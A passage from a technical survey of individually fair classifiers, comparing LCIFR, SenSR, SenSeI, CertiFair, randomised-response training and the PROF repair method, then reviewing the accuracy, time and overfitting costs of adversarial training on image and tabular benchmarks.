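| γ | Accuracy | Certified rate |
|---|---|---|
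| 0 | 84.36% | 6.15% |
| 0.1 | 84.62% | 9.23% |
| 0.2 | 84.87% | 12.05% |
| 0.5 | 84.36% | 18.46% |
| 1 | 84.10% | 33.08% |
| 2 | 84.62% | 52.31% |
| 5 | 84.36% | 61.28% |
| 10 | 81.79% | 62.82% |
| 20 | 50.77% | 100% |
| 50 | 50.77% | 100% |

Between γ = 0.1 and γ = 5, the certified rate rose by 52 points and accuracy barely changed. Adversarially training a logistic regression never raised the certified rate by more than about 7 points, so the encoder must account for most of LCIFR's improvement over the baseline in the main results, at least on the five datasets in the on/off comparison. On Crime, LCIFR raised the certified rate by 57 points, of which the encoder contributed about 50 or more.

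The percentages are out of 390 communities, so the highest and lowest accuracies up to γ = 5 differ by only three communities. Ruoss and colleagues reasonably attribute the small improvements partly to randomness in training. Their main results for γ = 10 differ from this table by one correct prediction and two certificates. This is the only indication of how much the results vary between runs, and it suggests that they vary little for this classifier.

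The main results for Crime used γ = 10, which was probably too high. It produced six more certificates than γ = 5 but also ten more errors. The search that selected γ for the main experiments covered only 0, 0.01, 1 and 10, not 5.

At γ = 20 the classifier gives every community the same answer, which makes it perfectly fair but useless. This happens suddenly because the producer minimises the prediction loss plus γ times the fairness loss, and above some γ a constant encoder gives the lower total. An encoder that sends everyone to one point has a fairness loss of zero and, with two equally common classes, a prediction loss of 0.69, so its total is 0.69 at any γ. If a useful encoder had a prediction loss of 0.40 and a fairness loss of 0.02 (invented numbers), its total would rise from 0.60 at γ = 10 to 0.80 at γ = 20, making the constant encoder the better choice.

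If the encoder brings the two classes too close together for the training radius δ, the consumer's adversarial training could cause the same collapse by setting all the weights to zero. The comparison with and without adversarial training stopped at γ = 10, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training would have prevented the collapse at γ = 20.

Ruoss and colleagues saw the same trend on all their datasets. They advise producers to raise γ until accuracy on validation data falls below what they need. This works on Crime, where a collapse to a constant guess lowers accuracy by over 30 points. On the German credit data, a constant guess is already 71% accurate, so a producer should watch balanced accuracy instead.

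Zhang and Sun later measured the training time of the complete method, LCIFR. On census data, 100 passes through the training set took about 497 seconds, roughly four times as long as ordinary training. They did not time the encoder's search and the classifier's search separately. For a logistic regression, the classifier's part could take almost no time, since the formula gives the worst point without a search.

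### Consumers who do not cooperate

The reviewer who asked for the comparison also objected that LCIFR requires more of the consumer than group-fair representations do, because the consumer has to care about fairness and know how to train a robust classifier. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* acknowledges that a consumer may refuse to train one, to protect accuracy or out of indifference.

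In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), the producer trains the representation against an adversary with direct access to it. A strong enough adversary limits how unfair any classifier trained on that representation can be to a group. Guarantees for individuals usually hold only if the classifier meets some condition. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) guarantees fairness to both groups and individuals, but only for classifiers that satisfy Lipschitz conditions. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, the consumer has to smooth its classifier.

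Whether the producer can guarantee fairness without the consumer's help depends on the similarity rule. If people are similar when they are the same in everything but gender, the encoder can ignore gender and map similar people to the same point. Then ε is zero, and every classifier treats them alike, however the consumer trained it. If the rule has a numerical tolerance, mapping similar people to the same point would put everybody at that point, because of the chains of similar people discussed earlier. A useful representation must therefore leave some distance between similar people, and an uncooperative consumer can place a decision boundary between them.

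The certificate theorem partly answers the objection, because it applies however the consumer trained its classifier. A bank that already has a classifier for the representation can have it checked without retraining it. If the classifier is a logistic regression, skipping adversarial training lowers the certified rate by at most about 7 points, judging by the 2020 comparison. With a deeper network, the bank could lose half its certificates, so the objection is much stronger in that case.

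The check also can't certify a decision that changes within someone's similar set, even if the consumer intended to discriminate, but it doesn't stop the consumer from acting on uncertified decisions. Ruoss and colleagues describe a company whose teams build models from the same data and may not care about fairness. The company can demand certificates from each team. For a consumer that actively works against fairness, they point to the 2018 work on group-fair representations as a partial remedy. It limits unfairness between groups, but two similar applicants could still get different decisions. A regulator who wants to prevent this would have to require a certificate for each automated decision, or human review of any decision without one.

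## How it compares with other ways to train for individual fairness

Most other methods avoid LCIFR's problem of uncooperative consumers because one party trains a single network directly on people's data. Many of them resemble adversarial training in that they look for a case near each training example that the network handles badly, then adjust the network to handle it better. They differ mainly in which cases they search and in how much one can prove about the trained network.

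### Searching along sensitive directions

Yurochkin and colleagues published one such method, SenSR (sensitive subspace robustness), a year before LCIFR. Their distance between two people ignores certain "sensitive directions". For the Adult census data, these are the gender column, the race column, and the weights of a logistic regression that predicts gender from the other features. Moving someone along this last direction changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the regression. SenSR therefore also covers stand-ins for gender, which a rule such as "same in everything but gender" leaves out.

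The worst case ranges over whole populations. The search may move people away from their recorded features, at a cost equal to the squared distance, as long as the average cost stays within a budget b. Labels may not change, and movement along a sensitive direction is free. Training solves

min over w of [ max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ b of E_P[ L(w, x, y) ] ]

where P₀ is the training population and W(P, P₀) is the lowest average cost of turning P₀ into P. An l-infinity box gives everyone the same radius. Here the budget is shared, so the search can spend most of it on the people whose loss rises fastest.

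A duality theorem splits this into a separate search for each person:

max over x′ of [ L(w, x′, y) − p × d(x, x′)² ]

The number p sets the penalty on distance. SenSR finds x′ by gradient ascent. It then raises p if the average cost exceeds b and lowers p otherwise, and updates the weights using the points it found, as PGD training does.

Suppose the loan applicant from the first section, who scored 0.52, repaid her loan, and racial group is the only sensitive direction. Changing her group from 1 to 0 carries no penalty and raises her loss from 0.47 to 0.79. With a penalty weight of 5, it is also worth lowering her income by 0.07, raising her debt by 0.05 and reducing her years in the job by 0.03, which brings the loss to 0.87. In an l-infinity box, all three features would have moved by the same amount. If the search could change the group coordinate without limit, her loss would have no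 upper bound unless the classifier gave group a weight of zero.

Yurochkin and colleagues give a statistical guarantee. They measure how far the search can raise the average loss above its ordinary value, and prove that this gap in the training data is close to the gap in the whole population. One part of the error shrinks as the sample grows, and another depends on how well the distance has been chosen. Like the bound of Wicker and colleagues, the guarantee covers only an average. For a neural network, the gradient search may also miss the true maximum, which would make the measured gap too small.

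SenSR's results depend heavily on the choice of sensitive directions. In another experiment, a network learned to rate words as positive or negative and was then given people's names. Ordinary training produced a gap of 7.01 between the average scores of typically white and typically African-American names. SenSR with directions learned from a list of popular baby names reduced the gap to 0.30, and accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. Using the 94 test names as the sensitive directions reduced the gap to 0.11. But the network then rated a sentence about Italian food 1.11 points differently from the same sentence about Mexican food, compared with 0.23 when the directions came from baby names.

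### Comparing two predictions

SenSR looks for a high loss, so it ties fairness to accuracy, as LCIFR's adversarial training does. Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *SENSEI*, separate the two. Their method, SenSeI, minimises

average loss + ρ × R(h)

where R(h) is the largest average difference between the predictions for x and x′ that the search can produce while keeping the average distance between them within a budget. The weight ρ sets the importance of fairness. TRADES makes the same change to ordinary adversarial training, and in both methods the fairness term needs no labels.

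A bound on R(h) also limits how many people's predictions can change a lot. If R(h) is at most r, the share of people whose prediction can change by t or more within the budgeted distance is at most r/t. With r = 0.02, for example, the predicted probability could change by 0.5 or more for at most 4% of people. For a neural network, as with SenSR, a gradient search gives only a lower bound on R(h).

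Yurochkin and Sun compare their results on Adult with the published figures for SenSR, using the same measures. "Spouse" is the share of people who get the same decision whether the record lists them as a husband or a wife. "Gender and race" is the share who get the same decision under all four combinations of two genders and two race categories. The last column shows the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies each income class.

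| Training | Balanced accuracy | Spouse | Gender and race | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 |
| Sensitive directions removed from the data | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 |
| SenSeI (ρ = 40) | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 0.043 |

Adversarial debiasing, the group method from the first section, halved the gender gap but made individual fairness worse than ordinary training did. Removing the sensitive directions before training achieved perfect consistency for gender and race with almost no loss of accuracy, but it hardly improved consistency between husbands and wives. SenSR improved that consistency much more, even though nobody had listed "husband" and "wife" as sensitive directions, but it lost four points of balanced accuracy.

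These figures can't be compared with LCIFR's results on Adult because Ruoss and colleagues used different similarity rules. Their combined rule required them to cover a continuous range of similar people, while "gender and race" requires checking only four versions of each record.

SenSeI did better than SenSR on some measures in the table and worse on others, so the table doesn't show that it is the better method. A test on toxic comments is more informative because Yurochkin and Sun ran both methods under the same conditions. They replaced words such as "gay" or "straight" with 50 alternatives and counted the comments whose classification never changed. The share was 62.1% after ordinary training, 72.9% with SenSR and 77.3% with SenSeI. The reported spread across ten runs is about four points for both methods, nearly as large as the difference between them. Balanced accuracy was 80.7%,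 79.4% and 79.1%, respectively. In a test on predicting occupations from short biographies, the two methods were practically tied, at 97.6% and 97.7%.

### An exact solver in place of the gradient search

Benussi and colleagues replace the gradient search with a mixed-integer linear program. They count two people as similar if the distance between them is at most ε, and they allow the network's outputs for two similar people to differ by at most δ. We call δ the output gap here because LCIFR uses ε and δ for two radii in the representation.

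For each training example, the solver finds the similar person whose predicted probability differs most from the example's. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this difference. The difference has zero weight for the first half of training, and the two terms have equal weight after that. Once training ends, a larger program with both members of the pair as unknowns computes an upper bound on the output gap that holds for every possible pair of similar people. This is a global guarantee, which LCIFR does not offer.

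One study compared adversarial training in the l-infinity norm with SenSR on four datasets, using the distance SenSR was designed for, a similarity limit of 0.2 and networks of the same sizes. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified output gap was smaller than SenSR's by an average factor of 27,739. Compared with networks trained without the sensitive columns, the factor was 78,598. Training took about three hours on average, and balanced accuracy improved slightly.

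The comparison uses the same data, distance and measure for both methods, but the average factor of 27,739 is less impressive than it looks. Outputs are probabilities, so no gap can exceed 1, and an average factor that large is possible only if at least one network had a gap below 0.00004, which is close to the solver's precision of 0.00001. When gaps are this small, tiny changes in them greatly alter the ratio. The measure also favours the exact solver, which directly reduces the largest difference, while SenSR controls an average loss.

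A gap of 0.00004 would also severely restrict the network. Getting from a probability of 0.25 to one of 0.75 would take a chain of similar people with at least 12,500 links, so the network must give nearly everyone in a connected group the same probability. It can still be accurate if these probabilities lie just above and just below 0.5, but then two similar people can get opposite decisions even though their outputs barely differ. A bank that makes yes-or-no decisions therefore needs a certificate that covers the decisions, not only the probabilities.

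### Penalising an upper bound

PGD can underestimate the worst loss. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) instead trains on an upper bound. It treats two people as similar if each feature differs by no more than its own limit, so the people similar to a given person lie in a box whose width varies by feature. A fast verifier computes linear bounds on the network's output over this box, and training lowers the resulting upper bound on the loss. No similar person's loss can exceed this bound, but the bound may be far above the true worst loss.

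They call this the local fairness loss because it covers only the surroundings of the training examples. On Adult, they trained four networks with it, each under a different tolerance, and then looked for violations among all possible people. For three of the networks, the certified share was at least 99.95% near the training data but only 57% to 66% over the whole input space. For the fourth, it was 81% near the data and 6% overall. (The global percentages count combinations of categories, such as one occupation with one marital status, however few people have that combination.)

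For the global check, Khedr and Shoukry place two copies of the network side by side and feed them a pair of people. The pair then counts as one input, so an ordinary robustness verifier can prove that no similar pair gets different decisions or find one that does. The same construction supplies a global fairness loss, an upper bound on the difference between the two outputs. These are their results for a rule that ignores the sensitive attribute and lets numerical features differ slightly:

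| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Local loss | Global loss | Certified combinations: ordinary | Local loss | Global loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 83.8% | 82.3% | 6.4% | 61.9% | 100% |
| German | 75.3% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 8.6% | 86.4% | 95.1% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 63.2% | 65.1% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.6% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 6.9% | 78.5% | 51.9% |

Their theorem guarantees fairness if the global fairness loss reaches zero. But the bound they minimise drops the condition that the two people be similar. This bound can reach zero only if the network gives everybody the same output, so for any useful network the proof of fairness has to come from the verifier.

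The 100% on Adult also has a drawback besides the two-point loss of accuracy. Because of the chains of similar people discussed earlier, a network that is fair to everybody under this rule must give all people with the same categories the same decision, so it can't use their age or working hours. On Law School, the global loss reduced the share of positive predictions from 21.5% to 9.1%, which suggests that the network was moving towards giving everyone the same answer.

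CertiFair takes far less time than training with an exact solver. Khedr and Shoukry report that Benussi and colleagues' solver-based method takes nine hours for a single layer of 100 neurons, while their own method, CertiFair, took less than 20 minutes for much larger networks.

### Worst cases that describe nobody

A search for the worst case can end at a combination of features that no real person has. If a dataset includes age and years of work experience, a search within an l-infinity box can lower the age and raise the experience until the applicant has worked since early childhood. Li and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 against methods like SenSR, whose perturbations ignore how features are related. They propose training on "antidote data", generated examples of comparable people that roughly follow the distribution of the real data, and they report little or no loss of accuracy.

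Ehyaei and colleagues, also in 2023, derive their perturbations from a causal model of the features and train against them, aiming to make a classifier both fair and robust. They use a causal model because features can affect one another. If race affects where someone lives, and the neighbourhood affects income, then changing only race does not describe the person who would have existed if their race had been different. The causal model gives a better account of who counts as comparable, but someone has to supply it, and two experts may draw it differently.

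The choice of inputs can greatly change how fair a network appears. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) counted how often changing a protected attribute flips a network's decision, both in the actual datasets and among 100,000 randomly generated inputs. For age on COMPAS, the decision flipped for 44.9% of the real records and 10.9% of the random ones. For gender on German credit, the shares were 2.6% and 7.4%. Fairness over all possible inputs can therefore overstate or understate how fairly a network treats the people who apply.

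LCIFR partly avoids the objection because its box lies in the representation. Moving one coordinate there can change several features together, and the encoder learns from real people which changes matter for the prediction. But the similarity rule still defines the similar set by the original features. The noise rule counts every combination of features within its tolerances as a possible person, so the encoder may still train on impossible people, and the box adds more.

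A regulator could exclude some impossible people by writing known limits into the rule, for example that years of experience may not exceed age minus 16. The solver can handle such linear constraints. Impossible people also do less harm in certification, where they can only make a proof fail unnecessarily, than in training, where they reduce the classifier's accuracy.

### When the rule only ignores an attribute

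Strong guarantees are easy to obtain for a rule such as "same in everything but gender". *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) enforces such rules at prediction time. It runs the network on every combination of values for the applicant's sensitive attributes, keeps the other features fixed, and returns the majority decision. Everyone who shares those other features gets the same decision, so the system is fair to every possible person under the rule, whatever the underlying network. A majority vote doesn't work for rules with a numerical tolerance, because the sets of similar people overlap. The majority decision around a 30-year-old may differ from the one around a 33-year-old, even if the rule counts those two people as similar.

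Zhang and Sun seek a guarantee for the same kind of rule by keeping a network fair throughout training:

1. They initialise the network with very small random weights and use Fairify to prove that no possible person's decision depends on the sensitive attribute.
2. In each training step, they use randomised response, a technique from privacy research. They keep a person's recorded gender with some fixed probability and otherwise swap it. At 50% the network would learn nothing about gender.
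3. They choose this probability so that, for the relevant weights, the updates associated with the different values of the attribute cancel out on average.

Fairify verified the initial networks for all six datasets, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each. On Census (the Adult dataset), COMPAS, Health and Law School, these networks were exactly as accurate as always guessing the same class, so they had not learned anything yet.

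The weak point is the claim that training preserves fairness. Zhang and Sun prove that a fair network is "expected to be" fair after one update, but the proof holds on average over the random swaps and for small steps. In the next proposition, they describe the trained network as "guaranteed" to be fair without justifying the stronger claim. They do bound the chance that an update strays by more than a given amount, and larger batches reduce that chance, but not to zero. Training involves thousands of updates, and one changed decision anywhere is enough to break global fairness. Running Fairify on the finished networks could have settled whether they were fair, but Zhang and Sun instead used the test set, where they found no one whose decision depended on the attribute.

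They criticise LCIFR because its guarantee is local, its computation is expensive, and it depends on a particular architecture. Their own training took 122 seconds for 100 passes through the census data, 2% longer than ordinary training and about a quarter of LCIFR's time. They also compare several methods on the same datasets, under the same kind of rule. In this selection from their results, the first number in each cell is the share of test individuals whose decision stays the same when the attribute changes, and the second is accuracy:

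| Dataset (attribute) | Ordinary | LCIFR | Exact solver | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (gender) | 96.4% / 83.3% | 100% / 83.1% | 94.7% / 83.1% | 100% / 83.2% |
| German credit (age) | 88.5% / 75.5% | 100% / 74.5% | 83.5% / 75.0% | 100% / 75.5% |
| COMPAS (race) | 90.1% / 72.5% | 100% / 66.4% | 95.7% / 56.0% | 100% / 67.8% |
| Health (gender) | 64.1% / 80.7% | 99.1% / 80.9% | 96.6% / 70.1% | 100% / 80.7% |
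| Law School (gender) | 25.6% / 84.4% | 51.1% / 84.4% | 98.6% / 75.7% | 100% / 84.4% |

On Census, the difference in accuracy between LCIFR and randomised response is about eight people out of 6,512. On COMPAS, it is larger, at 1.4 percentage points.

LCIFR's poor result on Law School, 51.1%, is identical to the certified rate that Ruoss and colleagues published in 2020 for a rule that ignores both race and gender. Its Census figures of 100% and 83.1% also match the ones they published. If Zhang and Sun reused the certified rates, they are wrong to conclude that LCIFR treated 2,191 law students unfairly, because a person without a certificate may still be treated fairly. A direct test of LCIFR's decisions could then have given a much higher figure.

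The exact solver's results support the earlier doubt about small output gaps. On Census and German credit, the networks trained this way changed their decisions more often than ordinary networks did. On COMPAS, Health and Law School, their accuracy was within about two points of always guessing the same class. One would expect this if their outputs cluster near the threshold. But Zhang and Sun used networks with five hidden layers, deeper than those in the comparison with SenSR, so the method may not have performed at its best.

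The comparison omits the obvious baseline, a network trained without the sensitive column, which would automatically score 100% for fairness. These elaborate methods are worth using only when the fairness rule also covers proxies for the sensitive attribute or small differences in other features.

### Repairing a finished network

A bank may buy a network from a supplier and have no access to the training data. Ma and colleagues developed PROF to repair an existing network in this situation. It resembles LCIFR in structure. All layers except the last act as an encoder, and the last layer acts as a linear classifier on the encoder's features.

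For each of the 100 people in its repair set, PROF computes a box that provably contains the last hidden layer's features for everyone similar to that person. It then runs 200 steps of gradient descent to shrink these boxes while also minimizing an ordinary loss on at most 500 training examples to preserve accuracy. Because smaller boxes don't guarantee equal decisions, a solver finally looks for the smallest change to the last layer that gives each person and everyone similar to them the same decision, whether or not it is correct.

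For this last step, Ma and colleagues replace the box with a tighter shape, because a box forces the solver to protect too many impossible points. Their example has two features, h₁ and h₂, and the output 1 − 0.1 × h₁ − 0.1 × h₂, which must not fall below zero. Each feature can reach 14, so the box contains the corner (14, 14), where the output is −1.8. No similar person can be at that corner, because the two features never add up to more than 16. Protecting the whole box, as LCIFR's consumer must, means shrinking each weight from 0.1 to 0.036. PROF tracks how both features depend on the original inputs, which limits their sum to 19.6 and allows weights of 0.051. The exact set would allow 0.0625.

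Ma and colleagues tested nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, under the rule "same in everything but this attribute". GRFT, the strongest of their three rivals on fairness, retrains a network to reduce the differences between the outputs for known unfair pairs. The averages were:

| | Original | GRFT | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair cases in the repair set | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
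| Unfair cases in the full dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| Unfair cases among random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | – | −3.32 | −2.27 |

The proof covers only the 100 repaired people and everyone similar to them. The other figures come from tests, though the tests are good ones because the datasets are large, with up to 48,842 people. A repair took 18 seconds on average, compared with about one second for GRFT.

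Much of the average improvement comes from age on COMPAS, where the share of unfair cases fell from 44.9% to 0.5% and accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.3%. On German credit, PROF removed every unfair case measured in the data, but accuracy fell to 69.7%, about the same as always guessing the more common class. Without the balanced accuracy, one can't tell whether the repaired network still distinguishes good risks from bad ones.

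PROF also handles rules with a small tolerance. When Ma and colleagues let one other feature vary slightly, such as weekly working hours by one hour, PROF reduced the share of unfair cases in the data from 6.68% to 0.52% on average. They did not include LCIFR or SenSR in any of these tests, and the original networks came from earlier work on fairness verification. The results therefore show how well PROF repairs an existing network, but not whether repair works better than training a fair one from the start.

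## Costs measured on image-classification benchmarks

Besides lowering accuracy, adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training, can fail in two characteristic ways, and may harm some classes more than others. Researchers have measured these drawbacks mostly on photographs, which have thousands of pixel values, whereas LCIFR's consumer trains on 20 coordinates. Some of the drawbacks should be smaller in that setting, but at least one should not.

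### Lost clean accuracy

Papers on robust image classifiers usually report clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) and accuracy under attack, but rarely how accurate the same network would have been after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that figure for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack.

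For 90 models, Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary network with the same architecture. Another 94 had no such figure, so Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy. Two models had no match at all. In this table, the radius is a share of the full pixel range, and losses are in percentage points:

| Images and perturbation | Models | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Loss of clean accuracy | Loss, exact matches only |
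|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

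The 17.5-point estimate for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, the same number Bunzel gives for that proxy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network of a similar type reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so Bunzel seems to have used the CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. The 14.0-point estimate from exact matches is better, although it comes from only ten models. Some of the figure captions are also unreliable. One puts the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model at 64%, although the average in the tables is 87.5%.

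The ordinary accuracies come from other projects that trained their networks differently. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were also trained on extra data, which may hide part of the loss in accuracy. The best models lose less than the average. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under attack. The newest entries date from 2024.

These losses are a poor guide to LCIFR. At the same radius, the loss is much larger with CIFAR-100's 100 classes than with CIFAR-10's ten, so the loss for a two-class decision should be at the low end. Small changes can also add up across a CIFAR image's 3,072 coordinates. When Ruoss and colleagues added adversarial training to LCIFR's consumer, they reported losses of 1.6 points or less.

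### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because ordinary training relies on features that are useful but easy to disturb. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. In a version with invented numbers, the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak features equals 0.3 times the label, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 100 has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

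An attacker who can move every feature by 0.6 shifts the mean of each weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label. A classifier that uses their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. One that uses only the strong feature withstands the attack, but its clean accuracy is 95%. A more flexible classifier has the same tradeoff, because the attacked weak features look exactly like those of the other class. With these numbers, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

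According to Morris and colleagues, Nakkiran replied that the loss of accuracy may come from classifiers that are too simple. Too little training data may also cause it. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even for simple data.

The theorem of Morris and colleagues on flexible classifiers supports Nakkiran. For smooth boundaries, the theorem's limit on how far the boundary moves typically grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates. The version for finite data is much less helpful because, with d coordinates, it requires at least about (1/δ)^(1.5d) examples, or 10³⁰ when δ = 0.1 and d = 20. A real classifier may need far fewer, but the theorem can't guarantee that.

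Kumano (2026) proves in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that the loss of accuracy can persist even with unlimited data. The paper studies simplified versions of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. These models learn a new two-class task from examples in their input. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the attacker can move a point by a limited Euclidean distance. If the features vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. The most robust classifier instead divides the mean by the variance plus a constant τ, which grows with the distance the attacker can move a point.

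For example, let one feature have mean 1 and variance 1, and another mean 0.3 and variance 0.04. The most accurate weights are (1, 7.5), which give 96.4% accuracy on clean data and 70.7% when an attacker can move a point by 0.3. The most robust weights against this attack are (0.83, 1.25), which give 91.8% on clean data and 80.8% under attack. A more complex classifier would do no better on either measure, because the best classifier for such data is linear. If all features had the same variance, the two sets of weights would be proportional and robustness would not reduce clean accuracy.

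Kumano also trained ordinary transformers on two-class tasks made from real photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%.

A loss of accuracy is unavoidable on tasks where the permitted change is large enough to erase differences that the classifier needs. A change of 8/255 per pixel is probably not that large for photographs, because people still recognise the image. Much of the loss in *VanillaBench* therefore probably comes from the limits of current training methods and data.

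For LCIFR, the outcome depends on how far apart the encoder places the two classes relative to δ. The consumer's logistic regression is also one of the least flexible classifiers, so Nakkiran's argument applies to it. Rivas and Frank's census experiment is consistent with this: adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy by 2.4 points for their logistic regression and by only 0.7 points for their small network.

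### A method that narrows the gap

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a smaller perturbation radius for training images that the network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify with a perturbation a tenth of the usual size. This raised clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness. Using a smaller radius for all the other images greatly weakened robustness.

RAAT, an adversarial training method, gives borderline images a smaller fixed attack radius. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both and blends the attacked copies into one image. Training then pushes the network's prediction for the blended image towards its predictions for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions.

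Compared with ordinary PGD training, RAAT raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, from 82.9% to 83.7% on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.6% to 58.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.0% to 25.7%. These figures are averages of three runs. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reaches 93.0% on CIFAR-10 according to Bunzel, so RAAT recovers less than one of the roughly ten points of clean accuracy lost to PGD training.

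LCIFR applies the same radius δ to everybody. Training with a smaller radius for people very close to the decision boundary might recover some accuracy, and these people are unlikely to get a certificate anyway. Ruoss and colleagues did not try this.

### Results on tabular data

Benchmarks on tabular data are closer to LCIFR's setting but harder to interpret. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, trained five types of network on five two-class tasks, including credit scoring, phishing detection and survival in intensive care. Their attacks preserve known relations between features and limit the Euclidean size of the change. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy or lowered it by at most 3 points in 21 of the 25 combinations of network and task. It lowered clean accuracy by 15 points or more in the other four, and one network's accuracy on the credit data fell from 67.4%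 to 0.0%.

An overall accuracy of zero is hard to reach on a two-class task, since even a constant guess gets one class right. The figure makes sense if it covers only one class. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which reuses three of these datasets, measures accuracy on the positive class alone and attributes the practice to earlier studies. On such a measure, a network that always gives the same answer scores either 0% or 100%. One network's rise from 79.8% to 98.4% on the intensive-care data may then mean only that it predicts that class more often. *TabularBench* shows that adversarial training sometimes collapses on tabular data, but its figures can't establish how much robustness reduces overall accuracy.

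In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used records from Lending Club, an online lender, and let the attacker change only features that an applicant could alter. They tested logistic regression, a simple neural network and a transformer. Training on a mixture of attacks preserved performance on clean data. Training on one gradient-based attack protected well against another but only weakly against random data corruption. This limitation matters less for LCIFR, which needs protection only within one box.

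Rivas and Frank provide the clearest comparison because they measured balanced accuracy with and without an attack. Under their strongest attack, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy by 7.8 points for logistic regression and 11.5 for the network, several times the loss on clean data. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a loss of one to three points for a small classifier on tabular data at moderate radii.

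### Running time

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the input. Training with K PGD steps should therefore take about K + 1 times as long as ordinary training, which is about twice as long for one step, eight times for seven steps, and eleven times for ten.

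In practice the differences in training time can be smaller. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that multi-step training of a robust image classifier takes about two hours, while the strongest methods that need two passes take 0.7 to 0.8 hours. Some of that time is probably spent on work that doesn't depend on the number of attack steps, such as loading data.

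The extra computation hardly matters for LCIFR's consumer, because a logistic regression needs no search and even eleven passes through a network with 800 parameters take very little time. The producer's 25-step search for dissimilar representations takes more computation than the consumer's training.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues reported in 2020 that if adversarial training goes on too long, accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines, even as the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists memorisation of training examples among the suspected causes and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. Early stopping keeps the version of the network that did best on validation data, and weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training.

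In Pan's comparison, adding averaging to multi-step training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10, from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 17.0% to 19.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Both versions already used the best checkpoint on validation data, so these gains are in addition to any from early stopping. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that most research on robust overfitting has produced heuristics and overlooked a flaw in the training objective, which BETA was designed to correct.

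*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers another explanation for the loss of robustness later in training. Early on, the network learns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, but it later forgets them and becomes less robust. If this is the main cause, a classifier that only approves or denies loans should lose less robustness, because a feature that both classes share can't help to tell them apart.

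Memorisation also requires more capacity than LCIFR's consumer usually has. A logistic regression with 21 parameters can't memorise thousands of people. The network with two hidden layers might memorise the German credit data, which has only 640 training examples, so early stopping would be an easy precaution there.

### Catastrophic overfitting

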